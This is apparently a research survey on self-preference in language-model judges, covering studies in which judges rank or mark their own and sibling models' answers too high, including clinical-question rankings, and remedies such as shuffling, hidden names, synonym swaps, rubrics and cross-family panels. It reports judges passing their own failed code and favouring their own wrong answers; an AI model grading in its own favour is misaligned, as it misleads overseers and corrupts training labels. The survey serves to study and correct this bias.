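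A small classifier identified which of three students had written a text in 82.4% of cases, so the students' writing did contain detectable differences. Judges may respond to such differences without being able to name their source. Li and colleagues had another model remove the original style or the formatting from the students' answers. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, removing the style lowered the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%. For those of Llama and Gemini, either change lowered it only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Style therefore explains part of the favouritism, although paraphrasing did not reduce GPT-4's errors when the researchers tried it as a remedy.

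The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama also suggest that the link between teacher and student can't explain favouritism on its own. Each judge had taught one of the two students, just as in the pairs with large scores. Perhaps these two teachers write so similarly that neither student's text was more familiar to its own teacher than the other student's was.

Awuni and colleagues measured familiarity by how predictable judges found each token of an answer. Judges gave tokens in a relative's answer an average probability of about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for answers from other families. Belonging to the judge's family raised an answer's odds of support by about 35% after controls for quality, length and general similarity. Also controlling for predictability reduced this to about 12%. The researchers do not claim that predictability causes the preference, and predictability could reflect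 shared content as much as shared style.

Shared mistakes are a further possibility, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) examined in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They measured the similarity of two models by how often they chose the same option on multiple-choice questions, beyond what their accuracy would predict:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}}-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

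Here $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the agreement expected of two independent models with the same accuracies. Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. After the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65.

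In one case, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Qwen 2.5 7B was less accurate on the multiple-choice version (41% against 51%). A judge that has learned the same falsehood as another model will accept the resulting error however it is worded, so rewording the answer would not remove this kind of favour.

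## Eight frontier models of 2026 ranking one another's answers

Most of the judges in the experiments on family preference were small or are now out of date. In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues reported on eight much newer models in a set-up that closely resembles the labelling of a training dataset. Each judge read a whole response pool, including the judge's own answer, in one prompt.

### The pools and the judges

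The questions came from Real-POCQi, a public collection of 620 questions based on queries US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) assembled it for *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. The questions span 30 specialties, and many are short and practical, such as how soon after delivery to recheck blood sugar in a patient with prediabetes.

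Ansari and colleagues used a more capable and a mid-tier model from each of four developers: GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash from Google, and Qwen 3.5 122B and Qwen 3.8 27B from Alibaba. Each model answered every question once, for a total of 4,960 answers.

All eight models then judged all 620 pools. The answers were unlabeled, and each judge received them in a different random order. Each judge had instructions to act as an expert US physician and not to work out which model had written which answer. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked the eight answers from best to worst without ties. The ranking did not have to follow the scores.

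GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback in much the same way, but its own answer was in fewer than a quarter of the pools, and no other model labelled them. Here eight judges ranked the same answers, so the researchers could make the fixed-answer comparison for every judge.

### Every judge ranked its own answers too high

On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges ranked it (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). In a list of eight, an answer can move seven places at most. The difference was positive for all eight judges.

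| Judge | Rank from itself | Rank from the other seven | Difference in rank | Own-answer win rate | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | 89.5% | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | 93.7% | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | 73.7% | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | 99.4% | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | 30.2% | +0.64 |
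| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | 56.8% | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | 59.8% | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 18.8% | 0.00 |

The two columns of average ranks are calculated from the published win rates and differences. The GPT judges favored their own answers much more than the other judges favored theirs. Other judges ranked Sol's answers just below the middle of the list, while Sol ranked them close to the top. Other judges ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers at almost the same level as Sol's, but Gemini ranked its own less than one place higher than they did.

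Opus's +0.97 is close to the largest difference it could have shown, about one place, because its peers already ranked its answers second on average. Its figure therefore can't be compared directly with Sol's. A fair judge that knew Opus's answers were the best would also have ranked them first almost every time.

The interval around 1.22 is narrow because the study used a large number of questions. It does not account for the choice of models, and a different eight could give quite a different average. Each model answered each question only once and judged each pool only once per condition, so the study does not measure how much the results would vary between runs.

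### What these rankings would do to training labels

If a developer built preference pairs from these pools, the top-ranked answer would become the chosen response. Ansari and colleagues report how often the eight judges together put each model first, but not how often each judge put itself first. Terra gave its own answer an average rank of 1.44. Since any answer not in first place is second or lower, Terra must have put itself first in at least 55% of pools. The eight judges together put Terra first in 17.5% of their rankings, so the other seven can have put it first in no more than 12% of theirs.

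| Model | First place in its own rankings | First place in the other seven judges' rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | At least 95% | About 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | At least 55% | 6–12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26–67% | 6% or less |

In the invented UltraFeedback example, GPT-4's bias raised its share of first places by 15 points in the pools that contained its answer. Terra's share of first places is more than 40 points higher under its own labels than under its peers' labels. If Terra were the only judge, the chosen response would usually be its own, while most of the other models would usually choose Opus's. The peers are an imperfect standard, though, because each also tended to promote its own answer, which left fewer first places for Terra.

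### Why scores and win rates disagree with ranks

Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of rival answers. Its answers averaged 4.33 out of 5 across all eight judges, so Terra's own average for them works out at about 3.7. Terra was presumably a strict marker that gave most other answers even lower scores. The score difference reflects both how strict a judge is in general and how it treats its own answers.

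This kind of strictness has little effect on preference pairs, because the script compares answers scored by the same judge. It would matter if a developer pooled raw scores from several judges or kept only answers above a fixed score. In either case, Terra's answers could be passed over because of Terra's own low scores, even though Terra ranked them first.

Qwen 3.5 122B, by contrast, marked its own answers 0.64 points higher than its peers did but ranked them above only 30.2% of their rivals, because the answers were too weak for generous marks to lift them far. Ansari and colleagues therefore use the difference in rank as their main measure, since it is unaffected by how harshly a judge marks overall.

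### Order, rubric and names

The researchers estimated how much each position in the prompt raised or lowered an answer's rank and subtracted that amount. The pooled figure did not change, as one would expect, because the random order put every model's answers in every position about equally often.

They then repeated the judging on smaller samples, with the same answers but different prompts:

| Condition | Questions | Pooled difference in rank |
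|---|---|---|
| Names hidden, with scoring criteria | 620 | +1.22 |
| Names hidden, without scoring criteria | 100 | +1.26 |
| Names hidden, on the questions used for the named test | 200 | +1.24 |
| Names shown | 200 | +1.15 |

The test without criteria had judges rank the answers on overall quality alone, to check whether they had been rewarding a style that the five criteria happen to suit. The bias stayed about the same (95% interval 1.16 to 1.36). Only Qwen 3.8 27B's result, +0.16, was no longer clearly above zero. Rankings with and without criteria agreed on 91.5% of pairs of answers and on the top answer in 87.1% of cases, but the full rankings matched only 16.1% of the time. Most changes were among answers of similar quality.

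Showing the authors' names lowered the bias by 0.094 places (95% interval 0.040 to 0.148), or about 8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's bias fell the most, from +0.78 to +0.54, but only Opus's fall of 0.11 remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing eight judges. Sol's bias barely changed, from +2.98 to +2.90.

This seems to conflict with the story-element experiment by Chae and colleagues, in which judges gave higher scores to picks explicitly labelled as their own. But a judge that reads "GPT-5.6 Sol" here may not connect that name with itself. Names also carry reputations. If these gave all eight judges similar expectations about which answers would be good, the rankings would move closer together and the measured bias would fall. Ansari and colleagues used only true names, so their test can't separate these effects. It does show that judges can favour their own answers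 without labels.

The medical specialty of the question made little difference to the bias, which ranged from +0.91 in radiology to +1.54 in family medicine. When the researchers shuffled the specialty labels at random, they often got a spread as large as that.

### Consultations instead of single answers

In a second experiment, the eight models played the physician in 200 scenarios from MedSP1000, a collection based on published teaching cases in which a "standardized patient" acts out an illness. Mistral Small 3.1, a model from outside the four families, played the patient. Each consultation had eight turns, four from each side. For each scenario, the judges ranked the eight consultations on the physician's part alone, first with the opening two turns, then with four, six and eight.

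The pooled bias was +0.57 places at two turns, +0.53 at four, +0.62 at six and +0.61 at eight, with no clear trend (p = 0.17). That is about half the figure for single answers. Ansari and colleagues don't explain the drop. Judges may have less of their own writing to prefer in a consultation, since the same patient model wrote half the turns and the physician's turns may be brief.

The consultations also provide a useful test of the measure, because the relative quality of some models changed greatly as the conversation went on.

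| | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 122B: own-answer win rate | 72.6% | 53.9% | 43.9% | 29.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B: difference in rank | +0.62 | +0.38 | +0.53 | +0.41 |
| Claude Opus 5: own-answer win rate | 51.6% | 60.9% | 72.9% | 88.4% |
| Claude Opus 5: difference in rank | +0.10 | +0.46 | +0.64 | +0.47 |

Across all judges, Qwen 3.5 122B fell from first place at two turns to last at eight, but it kept ranking its own consultations about half a place higher than its peers did. Opus's result at two turns was too small to count as evidence of bias.

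### Longer answers

Judges tended to rank longer answers higher. Among answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher, after controlling for its author and its position in the prompt. In the consultations, the difference was between 1.66 and 3.00 places. This is not necessarily a bias, because longer answers may contain more useful detail.

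A preference for length shared by all judges cannot explain self-preference, because every judge ranks the same text in the fixed-answer comparison. Length could still matter if a judge prefers a different length than the other judges do and writes answers of that length. Doubling an answer's length was associated with 0.54 places less self-preference on the clinical questions but 0.24 to 0.33 places more in the consultations. The clinical result may partly reflect a ceiling, since a model has less room to raise its own long answer when other judges already rank it near the top.

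### How much of the 1.22 is real

When all eight judges promote their own answers, they also push their rivals' answers down, which inflates the average fixed-answer difference by a factor of 8/7. Correcting for this reduces the difference from 1.22 to about 1.07. Ansari and colleagues note that the eight results for a question are related but do not make this correction, so the 1.07 is calculated here from their figures.

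The correction holds for the average even if some judges are much more biased than others. With $J$ judges, the pooled difference depends only on $\bar r_{\mathrm{own}}$, the average rank that judges give their own answers:

$$\bar D=\frac{J}{J-1}\left(\frac{J+1}{2}-\bar r_{\mathrm{own}}\right)$$

If all eight judges ranked a pool identically, their own answers would fill places 1 to 8, for an average of 4.5. The published win rates imply that judges place their own answers at 3.43 on average, 1.07 places higher.

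The correction is more complicated for a single judge, because a promoted answer pushes down only the answers it overtakes. When Sol moves its own answer from the middle of the list to the top, the strong answers each drop one place and the Qwen answers stay where they were. Opus's +0.97 may therefore be partly due to GPT judges ranking their own answers above Opus's.

Careless ranking can also look like self-preference. A judge that ranks at random gives its own answer an average rank of 4.5, which is better than the answer deserves if it belongs near the bottom. Qwen 3.8 27B would get its +0.32 if it ranked at random in one pool out of eight and fairly in the rest. Roytburg and colleagues control for such guessing with substitute answers, a step missing here. Random ranking doesn't explain the results for Terra and Opus, because the other judges placed their answers above the middle. It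 would have lowered those answers, so any carelessness in these two judges hides part of their bias. Random ranking could explain at most 0.2 places of Sol's +2.94. It also doesn't explain the result for Qwen 3.5 122B at two turns, when the other judges also ranked its consultations above the middle.

### How much judges favour their siblings

Judges favoured their own family's answers by 1.27 places (95% interval 1.23 to 1.31). That figure includes each judge's rank for its own answer, so Ansari and colleagues do not claim that judges also favour answers from other models in their family.

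The size of the family figure suggests that judges also favour answers from their sibling models. If only the model that wrote an answer favoured it, averaging its ranking with its sibling's would roughly halve the effect, to about 0.6 places. Solving the figures of 1.22 and 1.27 together, with the same allowance for rivals pushed down, suggests that a judge ranks its own answer about 1.07 places too high and its sibling's about 0.84. This calculation assumes that the family figure gives both judges equal weight. It also averages over four families, so it cannot show whether all of them behave this way. But if it is roughly right, most of the favour that a judge shows its own text extends to the other model from the same developer, and the judge favours two answers when a pool contains both.

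### Whether physicians would side with the other judges

The physicians' review is incomplete, so these results depend on rankings by other models. Sol's answers might be better than the other models ranked them, and Sol might be the better judge.

Physicians' judgments in the study by Feng and colleagues provide some indirect evidence against this. The 149 physicians compared answers to the same questions from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, without knowing which system had written them. GPT-5.5 came last on all five criteria, and on accuracy its share of losses exceeded its share of wins by 21.1 percentage points. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs of answers, again with the systems' names withheld. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility, and its ranking of the four systems tended to run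 opposite to the physicians' (an average Kendall's τ of −0.200). Gemini's and Claude's rankings agreed somewhat better with the physicians', at 0.467 and 0.267.

GPT-5.5 is an earlier model than Sol and Terra, so this doesn't settle whether those two were wrong about their own answers, but it does make superior judgment a less likely explanation for their large differences. It also gives little reason to trust the peers. The three judges' combined verdicts had an average τ of only −0.067 with the physicians' ranking, although a few reversals change τ a great deal when there are only four systems to rank.

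The physicians had their own preferences. GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons. On accuracy, it did about as well as its rivals when its answer was longer but trailed by 23.2 points when its answer was shorter. Two physicians who rated the same pair often disagreed, and only 149 of the 12,000 whom OpenEvidence contacted completed the survey. OpenEvidence paid the respondents and its own tool ranked first, though none of the researchers is affiliated with the company.

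Another clinical study, *The Unreliable Judges* by Alvarez-Arenas, Jimenez-Carretero and colleagues (2026), compared how six language models and 71 human experts evaluated written answers. It also found strong self-preference among the models. Neither the models nor the experts could reliably tell whether a person or an AI had written an answer.

### Whether the pattern extends beyond medicine

Medicine is only one domain, and thoroughness may matter more in specialist answers than in ordinary chat. Arena, which runs the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, reported in September 2026 that model judges chose their own responses 70% more often than human voters did. This figure is a ratio of two rates, so it can't be converted into places in a ranking. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports that the analysis used twelve judges and 1,460 English conversations,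 and that most of the judges favoured both their own responses and those of sibling models.

In that analysis, when all twelve judges chose the same response, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Even allowing for noisy votes, this is a reason not to treat the average of several outside models as the true ranking.

Han and Kim had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of chat answers that people had already voted on. All five rated Alibaba's models lower than the voters did. If the outside judges in the medical study had the same tendency, the higher ranks that Alibaba's Qwen judges gave their own answers may have been partly deserved.

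Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured their own developer's models more than the voters did, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated Anthropic's models lower than the voters did. GPT-6 Luna, the only OpenAI judge, showed no preference for OpenAI's models and strongly favoured Anthropic's. Luna was a low-cost model that agreed poorly with the voters, so it may not be typical of OpenAI's judges. Still, the very large bias that Sol and Terra showed on clinical questions may not apply to every GPT judge or every kind of prompt.

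## Shuffling the order, hiding names, rewriting and rubrics

A developer who wants to keep a single judge can still change its input. The usual options are to shuffle the answers, hide the authors' names, reword the text, or replace the overall score with a list of yes-or-no criteria. Shuffling is the most common and addresses position bias.

### How much the order matters

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that most judges favoured the first answer. Later judges differ more from one another. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic test, with 15 judges, 22 tasks and more than 150,000 evaluations. It measured whether a judge repeats its verdict on an identical prompt, whether it picks the same answer when the order is swapped, and whether it favours one position. *DIAL* (2026), a later paper on correcting position bias, reports that Shi and colleagues found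 that the effect of order varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison.

In *BayesJudge* (2026), three judges compared news summaries in both orders. When the verdict changed with the order, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the summary shown second 794 times and the one shown first once. GPT-4o mini chose the second 273 times and the first 27 times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was more balanced, choosing the second 68 times and the first 38 times.

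Haiku's position preference did not carry over to another task. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had 15 judges compare answers to factual questions, and Haiku had almost no preference for either position. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the first answer strongly enough to choose it about 81% of the time when two answers seemed equally good. A correction estimated on one kind of prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

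### What swapping cancels

Suppose that a judge's mark for an answer is a simple sum:

$$m = q + p_k + s$$

Here $q$ is the quality of the answer, $p_k$ is the effect of appearing in place $k$, and $s$ is the own-text effect, which is zero for other models' answers. Let $d$ be the quality of the judge's own answer minus that of a rival's. The own answer then leads by

$$d + (p_1 - p_2) + s \quad\text{when it comes first,}$$
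$$d - (p_1 - p_2) + s \quad\text{when it comes second.}$$

The average of the two is $d + s$. The position effect cancels, but the own-text effect remains in full because it has the same sign in both orders.

In a hypothetical example, the judge's own answer has a quality of 7.0 and the rival's has 7.5. Being listed first adds 1.0 to an answer's score, and being the judge's own text adds 0.8.

| | Own answer first | Rival first | Average |
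|---|---|---|---|
| Mark for own answer | 8.8 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| Mark for rival's answer | 7.5 | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| Lead of own answer | +1.3 | −0.7 | +0.3 |

A fair judge would put the own answer half a point behind. This one puts it 0.3 ahead, even after averaging.

Many pipelines would shuffle each prompt only once, to save money. That is enough for average marks, because over 10,000 prompts like this one, the position effect would typically move the average lead by only about 0.01. But each label still depends on which order came up, and the judge's own answer becomes the chosen response in half of these pairs, although it is always the worse one. Averaging over both orders makes the result worse, because it removes a position effect that had been hiding part of the self-preference, and the judge's own answer then wins every time.

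Without an own-text effect, a single shuffle would still mislabel half of these pairs, and averaging would correct all the errors. Random order gives no model a lasting advantage, but the errors it leaves pull win rates towards 50%, which helps the weaker model.

Another common rule counts a verdict only if it is the same in both orders. In the example, the two verdicts differ, so the rule would discard the pair. But if first place added only 0.2, the judge's own answer would lead by 0.5 in one order and 0.1 in the other, and the rule would count the wrong verdict because it was the same both times. A judge with little position bias can pass this test easily while favouring its own text.

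Full cancellation also takes more readings as the pool grows. A judge has to read a pool of four answers four times to see each answer in each place once. For UltraFeedback, that would have meant about 256,000 readings for each aspect instead of 64,000.

### Why more verdicts from the same judge don't help

Xu and colleagues show that no number of comparisons can separate an answer's quality from a judge's preference for a fixed feature of that answer. They model the probability that a judge prefers answer $a$, shown first, to answer $b$ as

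$$\Pr(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big)$$

where $\theta$ is quality, $x$ is the feature, $c$ is how much the judge rewards it, and $\kappa$ is the position effect. The data can reveal $\kappa$, because the same two answers appear in both orders. But if one adds any amount $\delta$ to the quality of every answer with the feature and subtracts $\delta$ from $c$, every predicted verdict stays the same. In the example above, an answer with a quality of 7.8 and no own-text effect would get exactly the same marks as one with a quality of 7.0 and an effect of 0.8.

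The researchers tested this on elaborate phrasing and list self-preference as another feature the model could include. Changing the assumed value of $c$ didn't affect how well the model fitted any of the 48 sets of real verdicts, even with 26 times as many comparisons. A majority vote over both orders didn't help either, because the biased judges still rewarded elaborate phrasing. On average, they found 61% of the best answers with or without the vote.

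Separating quality from self-preference therefore requires other information. In the fixed-answer comparison, that information comes from other judges. A developer can also show the judge two versions of the same content, such as one that looks like the judge's own work and one that doesn't.

### Hiding the authors' names

Hiding model names from the judge can remove only the bias that the names cause. It would have changed little for Tülu 3 or UltraFeedback, since Tülu 3's prompt already hid the names and UltraFeedback's probably did too.

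The story-element experiment by Chae and colleagues measured how authorship labels affect judges' scores. The ten judges, which included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had already scored the sets without labels. For each judge, the researchers formed 40 pairs, matching one of the judge's own sets with another model's set that the judge had scored almost equally. The judge then scored every set separately, three times labelled as its own and three times as another model's, so half of the labels were false.

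| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label shifted ratings by about 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, while the real author shifted them by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. False labels had as much effect as true ones. The effect was largest for originality and for how well the elements worked together, and smaller for coherence and for whether the story seemed worth telling.

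All ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's. Compared with their scores for unlabelled work, six judges gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under the "other" label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but more under the "other" label.

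The effect was weaker on longer text. The researchers repeated the test with research proposals that another model had first rewritten in a uniform style. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered those for feasibility by 0.12.

When judges see models' real names, reputation also affects their scores. Chae and colleagues describe an experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025) in which the name "Claude" raised scores from several companies' judges and "Gemini" lowered them. In a response pool, this would favour Claude's text whichever model was the judge.

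So it makes sense to hide names, especially as it takes little effort, but this did not stop judges in the medical rankings from favouring their own answers. Hiding names also doesn't work when a model grades a draft it wrote earlier in the same conversation.

### Changing a few words

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to disguise the judge's own text. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Two models each chose an option and gave a short reason, and then one of the two, acting as judge, picked the answer it thought was correct. The researchers kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was right and the judge picked the same answer regardless of which came first. They focused mainly on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong.

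An outside model, Llama 3.3 70B, then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Mahbub and Feng first tested five judges and found fewer votes for wrong answers of their own. They give exact figures for four more:

| Judge | Chose its own wrong answer | After two synonyms | Recognised its own answers | After two synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.2% | 66.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
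| Kimi K2 | 71.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 71.7% | 68.6% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% | 36.1% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

A fall of three to seven points is large for a change of two words. Human annotators found no difference in quality in 2,500 comparisons, and the judges reacted much less to the same kind of change in other models' answers, so the synonyms probably didn't cause the fall by making the answers worse.

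Mahbub and Feng conclude that the synonyms reduce self-preference by making the text harder to recognise. Their figures only partly support this. Mistral had the largest fall in votes for its own wrong answers, although it hardly ever recognised its own text even before the synonyms were added. Familiarity could also explain the results, since an unexpected synonym makes a text less predictable to the model that wrote it.

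The change also affected correct answers. When the researchers included cases where the judge's own answer was right, overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges but fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3, one of the original five. DeepSeek-V3 chose fewer of its own wrong answers, so it must have rejected more of its own right ones. The synonyms therefore partly penalized its own text regardless of correctness.

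It is also unclear how much self-preference these judges had. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the task with their control for hard questions, using three of the first five judges. Llama 4 Scout still favoured its own wrong answers by 6.5 percentage points. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B favoured other models' wrong answers over their own, by 6.5 and 7.6 points. For those two, the synonyms reduced errors that probably weren't due to self-preference.

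### Making both answers sound the same

A small disguise can reduce self-preference, but a complete one raised both self-preference and self-recognition when Mahbub and Feng tested it. They had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style.

Their explanation is that the answers still disagreed, and once the style was the same, the judge chose the one that matched its own belief about the passage. This is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain the increase. If style and belief both contribute to self-preference, removing the difference in style should leave the effect of belief unchanged. Perhaps the judges also weakened the rival's case when they paraphrased it, which the human check would have missed because it covered only the synonyms.

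In another test, the researchers swapped the explanations, so that the rival's correct option came with an explanation written by the judge, and the judge's wrong option came with one written by the rival. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option. Their own explanations apparently influenced them more than their original choice did, though those explanations may have been more convincing than the rival's.

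These results fit the weak effect that Chen and colleagues found when they gave all answers a uniform style, because any faithful rewriting preserves the mistakes in the judge's own answers.

Rewriting worked better for programs, at least for one judge. Mahbub and Feng had an outside model restyle code without changing what it did. When Llama 3.3 70B's own program was wrong and GPT-4o's was right, Llama judged correctly 50% of the time after the restyling, up from 39%. Llama 3.1 70B stayed at 37% in the same comparison with GPT-4o. The samples were small, often a few dozen cases or fewer.

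### What rewriting does to training data

Altering the answers causes a problem in training that it doesn't cause in benchmarks, because the student learns from the altered text. If a developer swaps in synonyms only in the teacher's answers and trains on the result, the odd word choices consistently distinguish those answers from the rest, and DPO readily learns such differences. If an outside model rewrites every answer instead, the student learns that model's style.

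It seems better to judge the altered versions and train on the originals. The judge then labels text that the student never sees, so the rewriting must not change which answer is better. A developer can check this for code by running the program, but most chat answers have no equivalent test. About 2% of the restyled programs gave different output from the originals, and the researchers discarded them.

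### Yes-or-no criteria

A rubric replaces the overall mark with specific questions, such as whether an answer avoids commas. These questions leave little room for taste, so they might eliminate self-preference. Pombal and colleagues tested this with 12 models, using objective criteria for instructions and code and a more subjective set of 48,562 criteria for medical conversations.

GPT-5's self-preference ratio of 20 on code comes from this study. GPT-5 wrongly marked as passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own programs failed, or 38%. For programs by unrelated models, the average was 1.9%. But GPT-5's programs failed only about 6% of all tests, so the extra passes raised its total score by about two percentage points. That could change the result of a comparison with another strong program, but rarely with a weak one.

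The effect was much smaller on simple instructions. Eleven of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two were statistically significant. GPT-5's answers broke 32 of the instructions, too few for a reliable estimate.

Nine open models judged the instruction-following answers with rubrics, with a single score, or by choosing between two answers. Self-preference was clearly worst when they chose between two. Rubrics were not reliably better than a single score, and asking about one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than asking about all the criteria together. A developer who builds pairs from separate marks should therefore get less self-preference than one who asks the judge to pick a winner. UltraFeedback is somewhere in between, since GPT-4 gave separate marks but saw all four answers at once.

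More reasoning did not reduce self-preference. When the researchers set Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort explicitly, even at the lowest level, its accuracy on the instructions rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6. It made fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of them were in its own favour.

No program can check the criteria for medical conversations, so the reference verdict was a majority vote of five models. GPT-5 gave its own answers about 4.6 points more out of 100 than its general leniency would predict. Removing the OpenAI model from the vote raised GPT-5's ratio from 1.54 to 1.67. Llama judges were less likely to pass their own failures than those of other models. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals increased self-preference more than criteria about accuracy, although the estimate for communication is very uncertain.

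Rubrics don't necessarily remove position bias either. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when a rubric offers five possible scores, their order can influence which one the judge picks. Rotating the scores balanced out this bias, but it clearly improved agreement with people in only 8 of 12 comparisons, mostly those with strongly biased judges.

Where a program can check a criterion, the simplest solution is to run the program and leave the judge out. For the rest, each remedy deals with a different part of the problem:

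| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| One random order per prompt | Any lasting advantage from an answer's place | Position errors in single labels, and self-preference |
| Average over both orders | The position effect in each pair | Self-preference |
| Hidden names | The effects of labels and reputation | Responses to style and content |
| A few synonyms in the judge's own answer | Some votes for its own wrong answers | Most of those votes, and some new errors against its right answers |
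| One style for all answers | Most differences in wording | Agreement with the judge's own mistakes |
| Yes-or-no criteria | The extra self-preference of head-to-head choices | Failures that the judge passes more readily in its own work |

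## Judges from other families and panels of judges

A judge still marks its own answers when a developer shuffles them, hides names or rewrites the text. The developer can instead use cross-family judging, in which models from other developers label an answer. They can also average the marks of several judges, or estimate a judge's bias and subtract it.

### What averaging does to one judge's bias

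Suppose $J$ judges mark an answer and the panel's verdict is their average mark. If only the answer's own model adds a bonus $b$, the average rises by $b/J$. With eight judges, a one-point bonus raises the average by an eighth of a point. This effect disappears only if the panel excludes each model's marks on its own answers.

Relatives have to abstain too. If $r$ of the other judges are related to the author and each adds a bonus $f$, the average rises by

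$$\frac{b+rf}{J}$$

Adding judges from families already on a panel barely reduces the panel's bias towards those families' answers. A panel with two models from each of four developers gives each family a quarter of the votes, and so does a panel with ten from each. Diluting the bias requires judges from more families, so that each family has a smaller share of the votes.

The medical rankings, in which eight models ranked their own and one another's answers, show how much even a small self-preference left in a panel's average can matter. Ansari and colleagues publish each model's mean rank across all eight judges, including the model itself. Adding an eighth of the model's fixed-answer difference to that figure gives its approximate mean rank without its own vote.

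| Model | Mean rank, all eight judges | Fixed-answer difference | Mean rank without its own vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | +0.97 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | +2.22 | 3.65 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | +1.24 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | +2.94 | 4.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | +0.65 | 4.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | +0.68 | 4.71 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | +0.73 | 6.61 |
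| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | +0.32 | 7.03 |

Removing Sol's own vote moves it from ahead of Sonnet to behind it and leaves the rest of the order unchanged. The panel had divided Sol's bias by eight, but Sol led by only 0.09 places, and the difference between the two models' biases was enough to move them 0.29 places relative to each other.

Removing Sol's vote for itself still leaves Terra's vote for Sol. Sol's answer also stays near the top of Sol's own list, where it pushes other answers down. A cleaner design would exclude a judge's whole family from its list, so that each of the eight models ranks only the six answers from other developers.

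Abstention needs more care with raw scores, because it can skew comparisons between models when some judges are stricter than others. Terra appears to be a strict judge, and it scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did. If it abstained from scoring them, their average would rise by about 0.09 points, while every other model's average would still include Terra's scores. Putting the judges' scores on a common scale first would prevent this.

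The $b/J$ rule applies to averages, and a majority vote can leave more of the bias in the result. Suppose three judges choose between two answers, and a fair judge would vote for the first answer 40% of the time, independently of the others. A panel of three fair judges would choose it 35% of the time. If the model that wrote the first answer is on the panel and always votes for it, that answer needs only one of the other two votes and wins 64% of the time.

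### A jury of three small models

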